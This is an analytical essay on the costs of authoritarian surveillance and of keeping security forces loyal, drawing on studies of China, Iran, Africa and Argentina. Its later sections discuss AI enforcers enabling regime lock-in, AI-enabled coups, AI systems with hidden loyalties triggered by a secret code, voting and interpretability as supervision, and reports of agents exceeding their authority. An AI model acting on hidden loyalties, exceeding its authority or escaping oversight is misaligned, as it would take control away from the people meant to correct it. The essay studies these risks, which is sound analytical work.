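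Anastasopoulos and Lian use China's pandemic controls as their main example of the calibration dilemma. The Health Code system gave people a green, yellow or red status, which could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter public places or even leave home. Some people with red codes had to quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. They add that in 2022 officials in Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest about their frozen savings.

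On 13 October 2022 a protester hung banners on Beijing's Sitong Bridge that called for elections and for Xi's removal. On 24 November a fire in Urumqi killed ten people, and many blamed the lockdown for the deaths. Thousands of people protested in several cities, and the largest crowds were in Shanghai, more than 3,000 kilometres from Urumqi. Anastasopoulos and Lian call Beijing's sudden retreat that December "threshold whiplash", a swing from tight to loose control.

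PRIO and Weber also report that these protests spread despite heavy surveillance, which is good evidence that surveillance can't reliably prevent mass protest. The case is weaker evidence about false positives. The codes were meant to find infections rather than dissidents, and the protesters were angry about the lockdowns as a whole, which even a perfectly accurate code would have enforced. Beijing also had economic reasons to change course, and its officials said the virus had weakened.

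### Iran's cameras

Iran's street cameras were a response to the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests that started in 2022, but they failed to prevent the uprising of January 2026. The main account comes from Anastasopoulos and Lian, who call the uprising the largest since 1979. They cite an article on the cameras from the Stimson Center, an American research institute, but give no source for their estimate of the death toll.

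The cameras were used to detect uncovered hair, so their failure to stop the uprising doesn't show what software designed to detect a planned revolt could do. The uprising does show that rulers still need people to enforce their orders. When millions of people disobey, false alarms hardly matter because there are too many correct ones to act on. If 100,000 people in a population of a million revolted, a 99% accurate system would flag 99,000 of them and 9,000 others. Checking the alerts at 15 minutes each would take 27,000 hours, and the crowds would still be in the streets. Iran's rulers cleared the crowds with gunfire, which required people willing to shoot.

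One such uprising is enough to refute the claim that AI surveillance makes revolt impossible. But we can't tell from it how many smaller protests the cameras deterred, because there is no record of protests that never happened.

### Does facial recognition reduce unrest?

Estimating that hidden effect requires comparing many places. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) compared Chinese prefectures in an earlier study also called *AI-tocracy*. They collected 9,267 reports of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database of world news, and searched about 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for police purchases of facial-recognition AI. One contract in the northern province of Heilongjiang required a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

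The police bought more of this technology after unrest had broken out, so the places with the most AI could also have the most protests, even if the AI worked. To get around this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects whether people take to the streets but doesn't depend on what the police have bought. An algorithm searched 18 weather measures for the combinations that best predicted local unrest, mostly on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. The economists then checked whether such weather led to less unrest where the police already had more facial recognition.

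Favourable weather added fewer incidents where the police had bought more AI. Suppose that it would normally add ten in a prefecture. If the police there had bought one standard deviation more AI than average (a fairly typical difference between prefectures), it would add about seven and a half. A similar increase in the combination of AI and high-resolution cameras would reduce the figure to about five. Cameras alone made no difference. AI purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect either, which suggests that better local government doesn't fully explain the result.

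The size of the effect is uncertain. With all the study's controls, the estimated reduction is 28%, but the margin of error runs from about 2% to 54%. Only about a quarter of the recorded incidents were protests. The rest were public demands and threats, such as boycott threats, though the results were similar for each kind. The police may also have changed their tactics when they bought the software, and the study can't fully separate the effects of the two.

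These results are compatible with the protests of 2022. The data end before then, and unrest that depends on the weather is probably easier to deter than nationwide anger. Protests could also have increased overall, but by less than they would have without AI. Beraja and colleagues say they don't believe China's stability rests mainly on AI.

In the same study, police departments hired fewer new officers a year after buying facial recognition, and a larger share of the recruits took desk jobs instead of going on patrol. The software apparently replaced some work on the street but created a need for people to analyse its output. The study doesn't compare the saving in wages with the price of the contracts, so it can't show whether the total cost of policing fell.

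## What does it take to keep surveillance systems running?

Police who buy facial recognition also have to keep it working. Rain and heat wear out street cameras, and their chips become outdated. The network needs replacement cameras, electricity, storage, data links, software updates, technicians and protection from hackers.

### The running costs of a camera

ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) analysed about 76,000 notices and related documents in which Chinese authorities sought or bought surveillance technology between 2004 and May 2020. Some of the notices show running costs. In 2019 Xiqiao, a town of about 300,000 people in Guangdong, wanted 300 cameras that worked with facial recognition. Its plan also included poles, lights and rented fibre-optic cables.

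Beijing wanted a platform for some 200,000 cameras that would keep all footage for at least 30 days and some for up to 90. At two megabits a second per camera, 30 days of footage would fill about 6,500 hard drives of 20 terabytes each. A capital city can afford that, but if the police learn of a meeting three months after it happened, the footage may be gone.

Servers need regular maintenance too. *Hardwired Repression* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the American research group C4ADS, describes contracts in Xinjiang under which the state-owned company China Telecom maintains server rooms. One contract covers a statistics bureau's servers for four years, and another covers the equipment of an education bureau and its vocational schools for one year.

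Every camera on a network is a possible way in for an intruder. Hikvision, the world's largest maker of surveillance equipment, has software that runs inside the camera and looks for altered files and suspicious network scans, according to ChinaTechNews' *Hikvision Fortifies IoT Security Protocols as Western Sanctions Pressure Global Surveillance Giant* (2026). Some of Hikvision's cameras have earned a top security rating, though the company helped write the standards for it.

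The table adds up these costs for one camera. All the figures are invented, and the real ones vary widely from place to place.

| Item | Yuan per year |
|---|---|
| Purchase and installation (5,000 yuan over ten years) | 500 |
| Network link | 600 |
| Repairs and cleaning | 200 |
| Software and security updates | 100 |
| Electricity | 50 |
| Storage | 50 |
| Total | 1,500 |

Buying and installing the camera is only a third of the total cost here. The largest item is the network link, and a police force with its own cables would pay much less for it.

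### China's ageing cameras

China installed much of its camera network in the mid-2010s and now has to modernise it. *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* (Olcott, Financial Times, 2026) reports that ageing hardware, fragmented software and limited AI have held the system back. Heat and humidity have also damaged many of the cameras.

Analysts estimate that the authorities spent 300 billion yuan on the first generation of equipment and its installation. Spread over ten years, that is 30 billion yuan a year, or about 2% of China's internal-security spending in 2022. The estimate leaves out running costs, the officers who use the footage, and the private cameras in hotels and shops that some police systems draw on. If running costs made up the same share of the total as in the invented example, the yearly total would still be only about 90 billion yuan, or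 6% of security spending.

Local governments can find the expense much harder to bear because it comes in bursts. ChinaFile found that an area's spending on surveillance technology sometimes equalled half of its public security expenses for the year.

The current upgrade began in 2024, after a series of violent attacks in public places, when the public security minister directed police to buy better equipment and use AI to predict trouble. Officers can search footage from Hikvision's newest products by typing a description such as "a woman wearing a red hat". The previous system could find a person automatically only if the police already had a matching picture.

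So far the upgrade looks cheap. In the 12 tenders that Olcott examined, budgets ran from just under 1 million to about 10 million yuan per district. Yaodu, a town in Sichuan, set aside 900,000 yuan for 175 cameras with software to detect abnormal behaviour, or about 5,100 yuan per camera. If each of China's nearly 3,000 counties issued one tender in this range, the total would be 3 to 30 billion yuan, at most a tenth of what the first generation cost. But 12 tenders are too few to establish an average, and one person familiar with Hikvision's business expects spending to grow rapidly.

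The budgets are small partly because many authorities are adding AI to old equipment instead of rebuilding the system. A Hikvision salesperson said that AI cameras could cost up to three times more than older ones. At three times the price, repeating the first generation's purchases would cost about 900 billion yuan, more than half of a year's national security spending. (This is an upper limit, since the poles and cables can often stay.)

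Some authorities therefore keep their cameras and replace only the servers that collect the video. The new servers analyse it on site, which also reduces the bill for cloud computing. AI can lower this running cost while raising the price of new equipment. The old cameras will still wear out, so the authorities have only postponed part of the expense.

Some local governments have paid even their existing bills late or not at all. In 2024 Hikvision announced that it was leaving five contracts in Xinjiang, and one person with direct knowledge of the matter blamed payment problems. Pei expects equipment in poor counties to deteriorate, which could happen if suppliers stop work over unpaid bills.

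Industry executives say upgraded systems save the police in Hangzhou a lot of time. They sell the equipment and gave no figures, so it is unclear whether the time saved offsets the cost.

### Thousands of separate buyers

ChinaFile counted more than 8,500 state and party agencies as buyers in roughly 22,000 notices of awarded contracts. Local police made up the majority, and about a tenth were party organisations. The agencies built their surveillance systems separately, so even an advanced system could lose track of a person who crossed a county line.

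In 2017, Shawan, a county of about 200,000 people in Xinjiang, had 484 cameras that fed several unconnected systems. A study for the county proposed 4,791 networked cameras and a platform that would also bring in pictures from hotels, petrol stations and schools. The Ministry of Public Security and its branches had at least six databases, including one for fugitives and one for people living away from their registered homes.

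Connecting such systems is costly in the way Tainter would expect. Linking ten databases directly to one another takes 45 connections, while linking them all to a common platform takes only ten. But the platform needs its own staff, technical standards and access rules. A language model might help by reading records in different formats, but the agencies still have to agree to share them.

In 2015 the central government called for all video surveillance in key public areas to be networked and aimed to cover those areas completely by 2020. Purchases of sharing platforms rose every year through 2019, but Olcott still found fragmented software in 2026, which suggests that poor coordination is hard to fix with money alone. The system can catch many people even with these gaps, and Samantha Hoffman, an analyst quoted by ChinaFile, warns against treating it as chaotic, because the authorities and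 the companies have also done a lot to standardise it.

Like other procurement notices, these don't show how well the equipment worked, and some of it was for ordinary policing. Raoyang county in Hebei, for example, spent more than 191 million yuan on surveillance, apparently in part to stop a gang from stealing oil and gas.

### Which chips does surveillance need?

American export controls mainly target the powerful chips used to train and run large AI models. According to C4ADS (2026), the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful chips since 2022, and refuses licences for China unless it has approved an exception. Most of the chips in a camera network are far less powerful.

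| Where the chip is | What it does | Effect of American controls |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Processes the picture and recognises simple events | Little, because Chinese companies make suitable chips |
| Local computer or server | Matches faces and analyses video from many cameras | Limited, because many suitable chips need no licence |
| Large data centre | Trains large models and runs them for many users | Substantial, though smuggling and exceptions weaken it |

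Hikvision gets the AI chips for its cameras from a Chinese company, Shanghai Fullhan Microelectronics, according to a person Olcott interviewed. As these chips improve, the cameras can do work that once required a data centre.

A small surveillance system needs little computing power. In October 2024, a vocational school in Xinjiang ordered one for 796,900 yuan. Fifteen Hikvision terminals control the cafeteria and building entrances. Each can store 50,000 faces and identify a person in under 0.2 seconds. When a student breaks curfew, the system sends an alert with a photograph. The facial-recognition software runs on ten desktop computers with Intel processors and Nvidia gaming graphics cards. Kondi found that graphics cards specified for the project fell below the threshold for export controls.

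China has become less dependent on foreign parts. An Associated Press investigation published by Fortune (2025) found that American companies had largely designed and built the Chinese surveillance state over the previous 25 years. Millward and Peterson (2020) wrote that China still lacked viable alternatives to the chips and storage it bought from Western firms. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026) describes a large domestic industry that increasingly limits what sanctions on foreign suppliers can achieve. The study covers police purchases in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, where Hikvision and other companies under American sanctions remain major manufacturers.

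Foreign companies are still part of the supply chain. Buyers in Xinjiang increasingly favor Chinese brands such as Huawei and Inspur in their tenders, but many tenders still call for equipment compatible with Intel, Nvidia or Dell products. One likely reason is that new machines have to work with old ones. Replacing everything at once would be expensive, so a buyer can depend on a foreign supplier long after a domestic substitute exists.

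Memory chips are another possible bottleneck, because cameras, servers and AI data centres all need them. Memory prices rose steeply in late 2025 as manufacturers shifted production towards chips for AI. A lasting shortage would make new surveillance equipment more expensive, but existing cameras would keep working.

Export controls on advanced chips matter more for the largest models. Without enough of these chips, Chinese companies may train weaker models or pay more to run them. Some get the chips anyway. Kondi cites a Bloomberg analysis that found Chinese firms planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in data centres in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai, though such data centres can serve many purposes besides surveillance. The police can also download an open-weight model instead of training their own, and nobody can withdraw their copy afterwards.

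### Buying a system from abroad

Most governments can't build a surveillance industry of their own. The Institute of Development Studies found that Chinese companies had supplied all 11 African countries in its March 2026 study. According to Tech Digest, the study found total spending of $2.1 billion and 35,542 smart cameras, excluding Zimbabwe's. That is about $59,000 per camera, compared with roughly $760 in Yaodu.

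The two figures aren't directly comparable because the African total includes command centres and other equipment, whereas Yaodu could connect its cameras to an existing system. But the gap suggests that fixed costs are a heavy burden for a country that is starting from nothing and has few cameras to spread them over.

Loans make such purchases possible. Semafor gives the example of a $250 million loan from China Eximbank, a state bank, tied to the purchase of Hikvision cameras and a command centre that Huawei or ZTE would build and service. If the loan ran for 20 years at 2% interest, the country would owe about $15 million a year. If the cameras wore out after ten years, it would have to buy new ones while paying for the old ones for another decade. Nyabiage reports in *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa with ZTE, Hikvision and Huawei* that Chinese banks increasingly fund maintenance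 as well, which keeps systems running but can add to the debt.

A buyer may also need the supplier's technicians. African Arguments recounts a 2019 Wall Street Journal report that Huawei employees had helped security agencies in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents. Huawei denied wrongdoing, and both governments disputed the account. If the report is right, these agencies had the equipment but not all the skills to use it.

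A government can buy a large surveillance system and gain very little control if it doesn't maintain it. In 2010 Nigeria hired ZTE to build a police communications network with 2,000 cameras in Abuja and Lagos. HumanIPO, citing the newspaper Daily Trust, reported that only 1,000 had been installed, that none of them worked and that vandals had damaged 130 in Abuja. Fortune reported in 2016 that the project ended in acrimony and legislative hearings. A broken camera may still deter people who don't know it is broken, but it can't help the police find anyone.

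Moscow's facial-recognition network is less dependent on foreign suppliers. Reuters reported in 2023 that three Russian companies and one from Belarus had supplied its algorithms, but that at least three of the four had used Nvidia or Intel chips with their software. Russia can therefore maintain and improve the software itself. Sanctions make replacement chips harder to buy openly, so Russia has to get them through other countries or switch to Chinese products. This probably makes the network more expensive, but it hasn't forced Moscow to give up the system.

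### Can a state free itself from its suppliers?

A large state can remove much of its dependence on foreign suppliers, as China has done with cameras and the chips inside them. The most advanced chips are harder to make domestically because they require machines and materials from several countries. But a regime that wants only partial control can manage without them. An older AI model may be good enough if the regime only needs its cameras to recognise known opponents at a railway station.

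A regime has to keep replacing its surveillance equipment for as long as it uses it. If cameras last ten years, a regime that survives for a century has to buy about ten generations of them, and throughout that time it needs either engineers and factories or foreign suppliers. A government that damages its economy or drives away its engineers may find this difficult even if each camera is cheap.

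Small states will probably remain dependent on others, but a single supplier has limited power over them. African governments have also bought surveillance equipment from South Korea, Israel, France and the United States, among others, and buyers can often switch sellers, as they can with internet filters. But switching may mean replacing servers and retraining staff, which a government in debt can't easily afford. Malawi avoided this problem by rejecting the package Chinese companies offered. It was the only one of five countries in an earlier Institute of Development Studies study to do so.

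## Who guards the guards, and could AI do it more cheaply?

The people a ruler employs to control everyone else can overthrow him, whereas a camera can't. Scharpf and Gläßel's *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations* recounts how this happened in Argentina. Two guerrilla groups were fighting the elected government of Isabel Perón, and by 1975 the army had pressed her into putting it in charge of all internal security. In March 1976 its generals overthrew her and set up a junta.

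The weapons, training and good information that a force needs to defend a ruler would also help it replace him. He can't frighten it into obedience without another armed force. *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Origins of Military Dictatorships* (Svolik 2012) opens with David Hume's observation that a sultan or emperor might drive his subjects like animals, but had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion".

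Coups have removed far more dictators than popular revolts. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites figures showing that coups accounted for over two-thirds of unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. A ruler must therefore use some of his resources to control his own security forces.

### Why supervisors are the cheap part

Suppose a secret police force has 100,000 agents and each supervisor can oversee ten people. The agents need 10,000 supervisors, who need 1,000 of their own, and so on up to a single chief. That makes 11,111 supervisors, or about 11% of the number of agents. A force of a million would need 111,111, which is the same share. If each supervisor could oversee five people, the share would still be only about 25%.

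The other costs of keeping guards loyal can be much larger. Senior security officials often get privileges such as good housing and priority in hospitals. A ruler may also pay for a second security agency to watch the first. The table lists invented prices for these costs.

| Item | Million dollars per year |
|---|---|
| 100,000 agents at $10,000 each | 1,000 |
| 11,111 supervisors at $20,000 each | 222 |
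| Privileges worth half of everyone's pay | 611 |
| A rival agency half the size, with the same pay and privileges | 917 |

Supervisors account for only 8% of the total. The rival agency might also do useful work against the opposition, in which case only part of its cost is an agency cost.

Control also suffers when subordinates withhold information, though this loss doesn't appear in a budget. If an agent leaves a tenth of the bad news out of his report, and each of the four levels between him and the chief leaves out a tenth of what remains, the chief hears only 59% of it. Hiring more supervisors wouldn't help if it added another level.

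### When do generals turn on a ruler?

McMahon and Slantchev built a model of a general who has to decide whether to stay loyal. After he decides, a threat arrives from outside the government, which can be a foreign army or a domestic revolt. A general who has seized power has to defeat this threat to keep it, and a loyal one has to defeat it to keep his position. If ruling the country is worth 1 to him and losing everything is worth 0, the model gives:

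**Gain from a coup = T × (C − B) − cost of the coup**

T is his chance of defeating the outside threat, C is his chance of defeating the ruler's own guards, and B is what his present position is worth to him. As an invented example, suppose B is 0.4, the coup reduces his payoff by 0.1, and his troops are three times as strong as the ruler's guards, which in the model makes C 75%.

| Strength of the outside threat | Chance of defeating it | Value of staying loyal | Value of a coup |
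|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the ruler's guards | 75% | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Nine times the ruler's guards | 25% | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The general attempts a coup when the threat is small. When the threat is large, he stays loyal because he would probably lose the country soon after seizing it. This contradicts the usual view that coups are most likely when danger forces rulers to build up their armies.

In the model, a ruler who knows the size of the threat can always keep the general loyal with some mix of benefits and limits on the general's power, though this may weaken the army. The ruler can get this mix wrong when the general knows more about the threat than he does. If the ruler prepares for the large threat and the general knows that only the small one is coming, the general has a strong army and little to fear after a coup. If the ruler underestimates the threat, the army is loyal but too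 weak to defeat it.

Officials who deal with protests can have the same advantage. *Functionaries of Repression* (2025) notes that some of them know better than their superiors which protests repression can't stop, which gives them a chance to defy orders. An official who doesn't want to break up a march can claim that force wouldn't have stopped it.

AI could lower the risk of a coup without replacing any soldiers. Software that analysed reports and camera footage directly for the ruler would narrow the gap between what he knows and what his generals know. McMahon and Slantchev find that the guardianship dilemma weakens as this gap closes.

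However, the model assumes that the general fights the outside threat whether or not he stays loyal. A real commander can also be disloyal by standing aside and waiting for the next government, as the commanders in Leipzig did when they let the crowd march, and better information doesn't give him a reason to shoot.

### Rival agencies and Soviet secrecy

Many rulers divide their security forces so that no single force can seize power. In *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016), a comparison of Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines, the political scientist Sheena Greitens argues that a ruler who mainly fears a coup builds rival agencies and staffs them from a narrow social group. Such agencies withhold information from one another and have few contacts in the rest of society. They know too little to pick out real opponents, so they use more violence against more people.

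If she is right, guarding against a coup makes controlling everyone else more expensive and less accurate. Her three cases let us examine closely how this works, but not estimate precisely how large the effect is. Argentina also shows that a unified apparatus can be extremely violent. After the coup, the junta's main secret police unit, Intelligence Battalion 601, received reports from all the army's units and the other intelligence agencies, and it still took part in the disappearance of thousands of people.

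Secrecy is another protection that takes a lot of work. The economic historian Mark Harrison studied how the Soviet KGB handled secret papers in Lithuania. Officials had to register each document and account for it later. The registers were also secret, so officials had to account for those too. In *Secret Leviathan* (2023), Harrison argues that secrecy made the Soviet regime more secure but its government less capable.

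Software would remove much of this paperwork, because it can record at almost no cost who opened which document. It wouldn't help an official who makes a bad decision because nobody is allowed to tell him the facts. A faster filing system wouldn't have helped East Germany's chief planner, for example, who couldn't find out what the Stasi's staff cost.

### What corruption does to a security force

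*Preventive Repression* (Dragu and Przeworski, 2018) models two ways security officers can exploit their position. In the first, called politics, officers use their influence to take some of the ruler's gains from power, for example by demanding a larger budget. In the second, called corruption, they enrich themselves without taking anything from the ruler, for example by accepting bribes from smugglers.

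In the model, a ruler is better off, and more likely to stay in power, when officers can play politics but cannot be corrupt. Although someone else pays for corruption, it distorts officers' incentives, so they do a worse job of preventing threats to the ruler. The officers are also better off without the option of corruption. If the model is right, local police who raise money through inflated fines, as some do in China, may weaken the regime even while they reduce its wage bill.

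Corruption also makes security budgets harder to interpret. In *Strength in Numbers*, Dragu and Gieczewski (2024) show in a model that, as corruption and other agency problems grow, a ruler can spend more on security and still be less able to repress. Suppose a ruler has 60,000 honest officers. Corruption then spreads until the average officer does only half his work, and the ruler hires 20,000 more. His payroll has risen by a third, but he gets the work of only 40,000 honest officers, a third less than before.

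### Who joins the secret police?

An officer of the Greek military police explained its recruitment by saying, "We don't want clever people. We want mediocrities." Scharpf and Gläßel studied whether secret police forces really attract weaker officers, and why. They collected the career records of 4,287 Argentine army officers who graduated from the military academy between 1947 and 1975, 152 of whom served in Battalion 601, a secret police unit.

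The Argentine army promoted officers largely on merit and forced many who missed promotion to retire. Officers with poor grades seldom got the advanced training they needed for higher ranks. Secret police work gave them a chance to prove their commitment. They faced little competition for it, because officers with better prospects had no reason to take a job that involved kidnapping and torture. Brazilian secret policemen who did similar work suffered from insomnia, high blood pressure and depression.

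The records fit this explanation. A typical infantry officer had a 2.5% chance of serving in the battalion if he had finished at the top of his class and a 9% chance if he had finished at the bottom. The difference remained after Scharpf and Gläßel accounted for officers' ages and training and, roughly, for their social background. Many members of the battalion later got advanced training they would probably have missed otherwise.

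Even so, about nine out of ten officers at the bottom of the class never joined, so poor grades explain only a small part of who became a secret policeman. Argentina is also only one case, although *The secret police playbook* describes a later book that adds Nazi Germany, Stalin's Soviet Union and The Gambia.

It is less clear how much a lack of talent among officers harms a ruler. McMahon and Slantchev argue that he should always prefer a capable officer with fewer resources to an incompetent one with more, because he must pay for the resources but gets the talent free. The Argentine records suggest that capable officers prefer other work, which is one reason he may not get them. But mediocre officers were evidently good enough to kidnap and kill on a large scale. Their lack of skill may matter more in a regime that relies on identifying opponents accurately and watching them secretly.

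### Could AI replace the guards?

Machines that don't tire of the work, want promotion or hesitate to shoot would remove many of these costs. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that such machines could keep a regime in power for millions of years. Their report, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, claims only that this is feasible and doesn't estimate how likely it is.

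A regime's aims are hard to preserve because human successors reinterpret the founder's wishes and written instructions can't cover every new situation. An AI system could store those aims in far more detail and judge new cases by them. Software can detect and correct copying errors, and copies kept in many places would survive any local disaster. When a hard question came up, the regime could start a fresh copy of the original system and ask it.

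The regime would then use AI systems in place of its soldiers, police and officials. A coup needs people the regime depends on to support it, or at least to let it happen. If no such people remained and the AI systems shared the regime's aims, the danger of a coup would disappear. A popular revolt could still break out, but the AI systems used against it would not change sides.

AI would also solve the problem of succession, since software doesn't age. How much this matters is uncertain. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which Forethought also cites, indicates that dictators who didn't age would stay in power only about four years longer on average.

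The argument has three main conditions:

- AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.
- Its developers have solved the alignment problem, which means they can make AI systems reliably pursue the aims they intend.
- The regime has uncontested military and economic dominance, for example because most of the world's powers agreed to set it up.

The third condition makes the second easier to meet. A regime without rivals can ban competing AI and spend years testing its own, even if that makes its systems slow and expensive. It also doesn't need superhuman AI. A dictator who governs one country among many can't wait that long, because a foreign army with faster, less tested systems might defeat him.

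### How cheap is "economically cheap"?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that a dominant regime would find it "economically cheap" to watch people as much as it needed to. As an extreme case, they imagine one human-level AI system watching each person at all times. They estimate that eight powerful chips, which cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022, could do at least roughly as much computing as a human brain.

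At that price, watching one person around the clock would cost $87,600 a year, over six times China's output per person. Human watchers paid $4 an hour would cost about $35,000, so their argument depends on computing becoming much cheaper. Its price has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, which would bring the yearly cost down to between $14,600 and $292 after ten years. They also expect advanced AI to make the world much richer.

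This is far more surveillance than reading someone's messages with a simple model, which costs a few cents a year. A regime with automated enforcers might not need to watch everyone even that closely. In Forethought's account, it would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space. Ordinary criticism would hardly matter, since it couldn't persuade the automated enforcers to change sides.

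Loyal machines would reduce both the quantity that a regime has to control and the unit cost in the formula for the burden of control. Today's rulers censor calls to protest partly because a large enough crowd may win over the police. A regime that no longer had this worry could allow far more free speech and still be harder to remove than today's regimes. It might also spend less on [winning the public's support](#).

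### AI and coups

The same technology could help someone else seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attack. They think heads of state, military officials and leaders of the most advanced AI projects are most likely to use it for a coup, and that this could happen even in an established democracy.

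The summary of *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators rely on other people today, because armies need personnel and governments need civil servants. These people can refuse to take part in a coup or a massacre. An AI workforce loyal only to the dictator would remove that safeguard.

The report identifies two other dangers. AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems. Both could threaten a dictator as well as a democracy. An engineer who gave the army's AI a hidden loyalty to himself could take over the army without needing support from officers, some of whom might have betrayed the plot.

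To reduce these risks, Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties and buying AI for critical systems from several independent providers. A dictator could adopt both measures to protect himself. But using several providers would bring back some of the expense of rival agencies, since he would have to pay for overlapping systems and make them work together.

### Who would supervise the AI?

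AI enforcers need supervision too, and Forethought proposes that other AI systems provide most of it. The regime could test each system in simulated crises, inspect its internal computations and regularly reset it to an earlier, tested state. Systems with less exposure to new information would check the decisions of those with more. Many copies could vote on important decisions.

Testing software is cheaper than vetting people because most of the expense is a fixed cost. A ruler has to vet 100,000 officers one by one, but he can test one AI system and copy it 100,000 times. The drawback is that every copy has the same hidden flaws.

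Suppose each copy makes the wrong decision in 1% of cases. If their errors are independent, adding copies quickly makes a wrong majority vote extremely rare. The last column adds a flaw that makes all copies fail together in 0.5% of cases.

| Copies voting | Wrong decisions, independent errors | Wrong decisions, with the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.53% |
| 11 | Less than 0.0000001% | 0.5% |

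Adding more copies does almost nothing about a flaw they all share. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that errors may not be independent when something interferes with many systems at once. They would vary the copies' backgrounds and the information each receives, which should help unless the flaw lies in what the copies still have in common. Their main doubt about whether control can be kept is hacking, because a single attack might do worldwide damage where power is highly centralised.

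Tests can also miss a flaw that appears only in response to an input the testers can't produce. For example, a system with a secret loyalty could behave perfectly until it receives a code known only to one engineer. Forethought suggests supervising a system more closely whenever it receives an unfamiliar input, and using tools that read its internal computations. It is uncertain whether such tools will become good enough.

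In 2026, AI developers reported that some of their agents had exceeded their authority. Those agents weren't police or soldiers, and later systems may be more reliable. But a ruler who replaced his guards with similar systems now would risk having them exceed their authority too, and the lock-in argument assumes that this risk has already been removed.

A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who seizes power with AI would make it easier for the AI to seize power itself, because they would have to trust it and couldn't easily use humans to check it. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, likewise expects authoritarian states to be as vulnerable as democracies to losing control of the AI they build into government. He supports this mainly by comparing AI to market crashes and pollution, which even strong states can't keep out, so his claim is more a warning than a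 finding.

### The people who hold the keys

Even if the AI obeys perfectly, the ruler still has to worry about the people who can change its instructions. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) treats the question of "who controls those who control the AI" as the old problem of guarding the guards. The new guards would be the engineers who update the software, the managers of the data centres and anyone else with the passwords.

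There would be far fewer administrators than soldiers, so the ruler could pay each one extremely well and watch them all closely. But each would be more dangerous than a soldier who refuses an order, because an administrator who rewrites the orders might turn the whole army against the ruler.

Suppose ten administrators could each do this alone, and each has a 0.1% chance of betraying the ruler in any year. The chance of at least one betrayal is about 10% over a decade, which a dictator might accept. Over a century it is 63%, which is far too high for a regime meant to last forever. The ruler could require several administrators to approve every change, but they could conspire with each other.

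Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a system that would eventually have no human administrators. That would remove the risk of betrayal by an administrator, but also the last people who could correct the AI if its aims turned out to be wrong. Even the ruler might be unable to change those aims.

### Replacing only some of the guards

A ruler can get some of the benefits long before AI can do every job. Soldiers who know that machines could replace them have less power to demand higher pay. He could also use AI to watch the guards he still has. At 7 cents per person, reading the messages of 100,000 agents for a year would cost $7,000, plus the fixed cost of the system. He already controls their offices and work phones, so their messages would be easier to collect than the general population's.

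However, the agents would be harder to catch than ordinary people. Scharpf and Gläßel note that secret policemen are experts in espionage and counterespionage, and that monitoring doesn't change what they want. Agents plotting a coup would know to avoid using their phones. False alarms would also cast suspicion on people the ruler needs, and a loyal officer who was wrongly suspected might stop being loyal.

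Partial automation also leaves someone in charge of the machines, and for a small state that may be a foreign supplier. Geedge already updates its customers' internet filters remotely from China. A government that bought automated police on similar terms would be relying on a foreign company as one of its guards.
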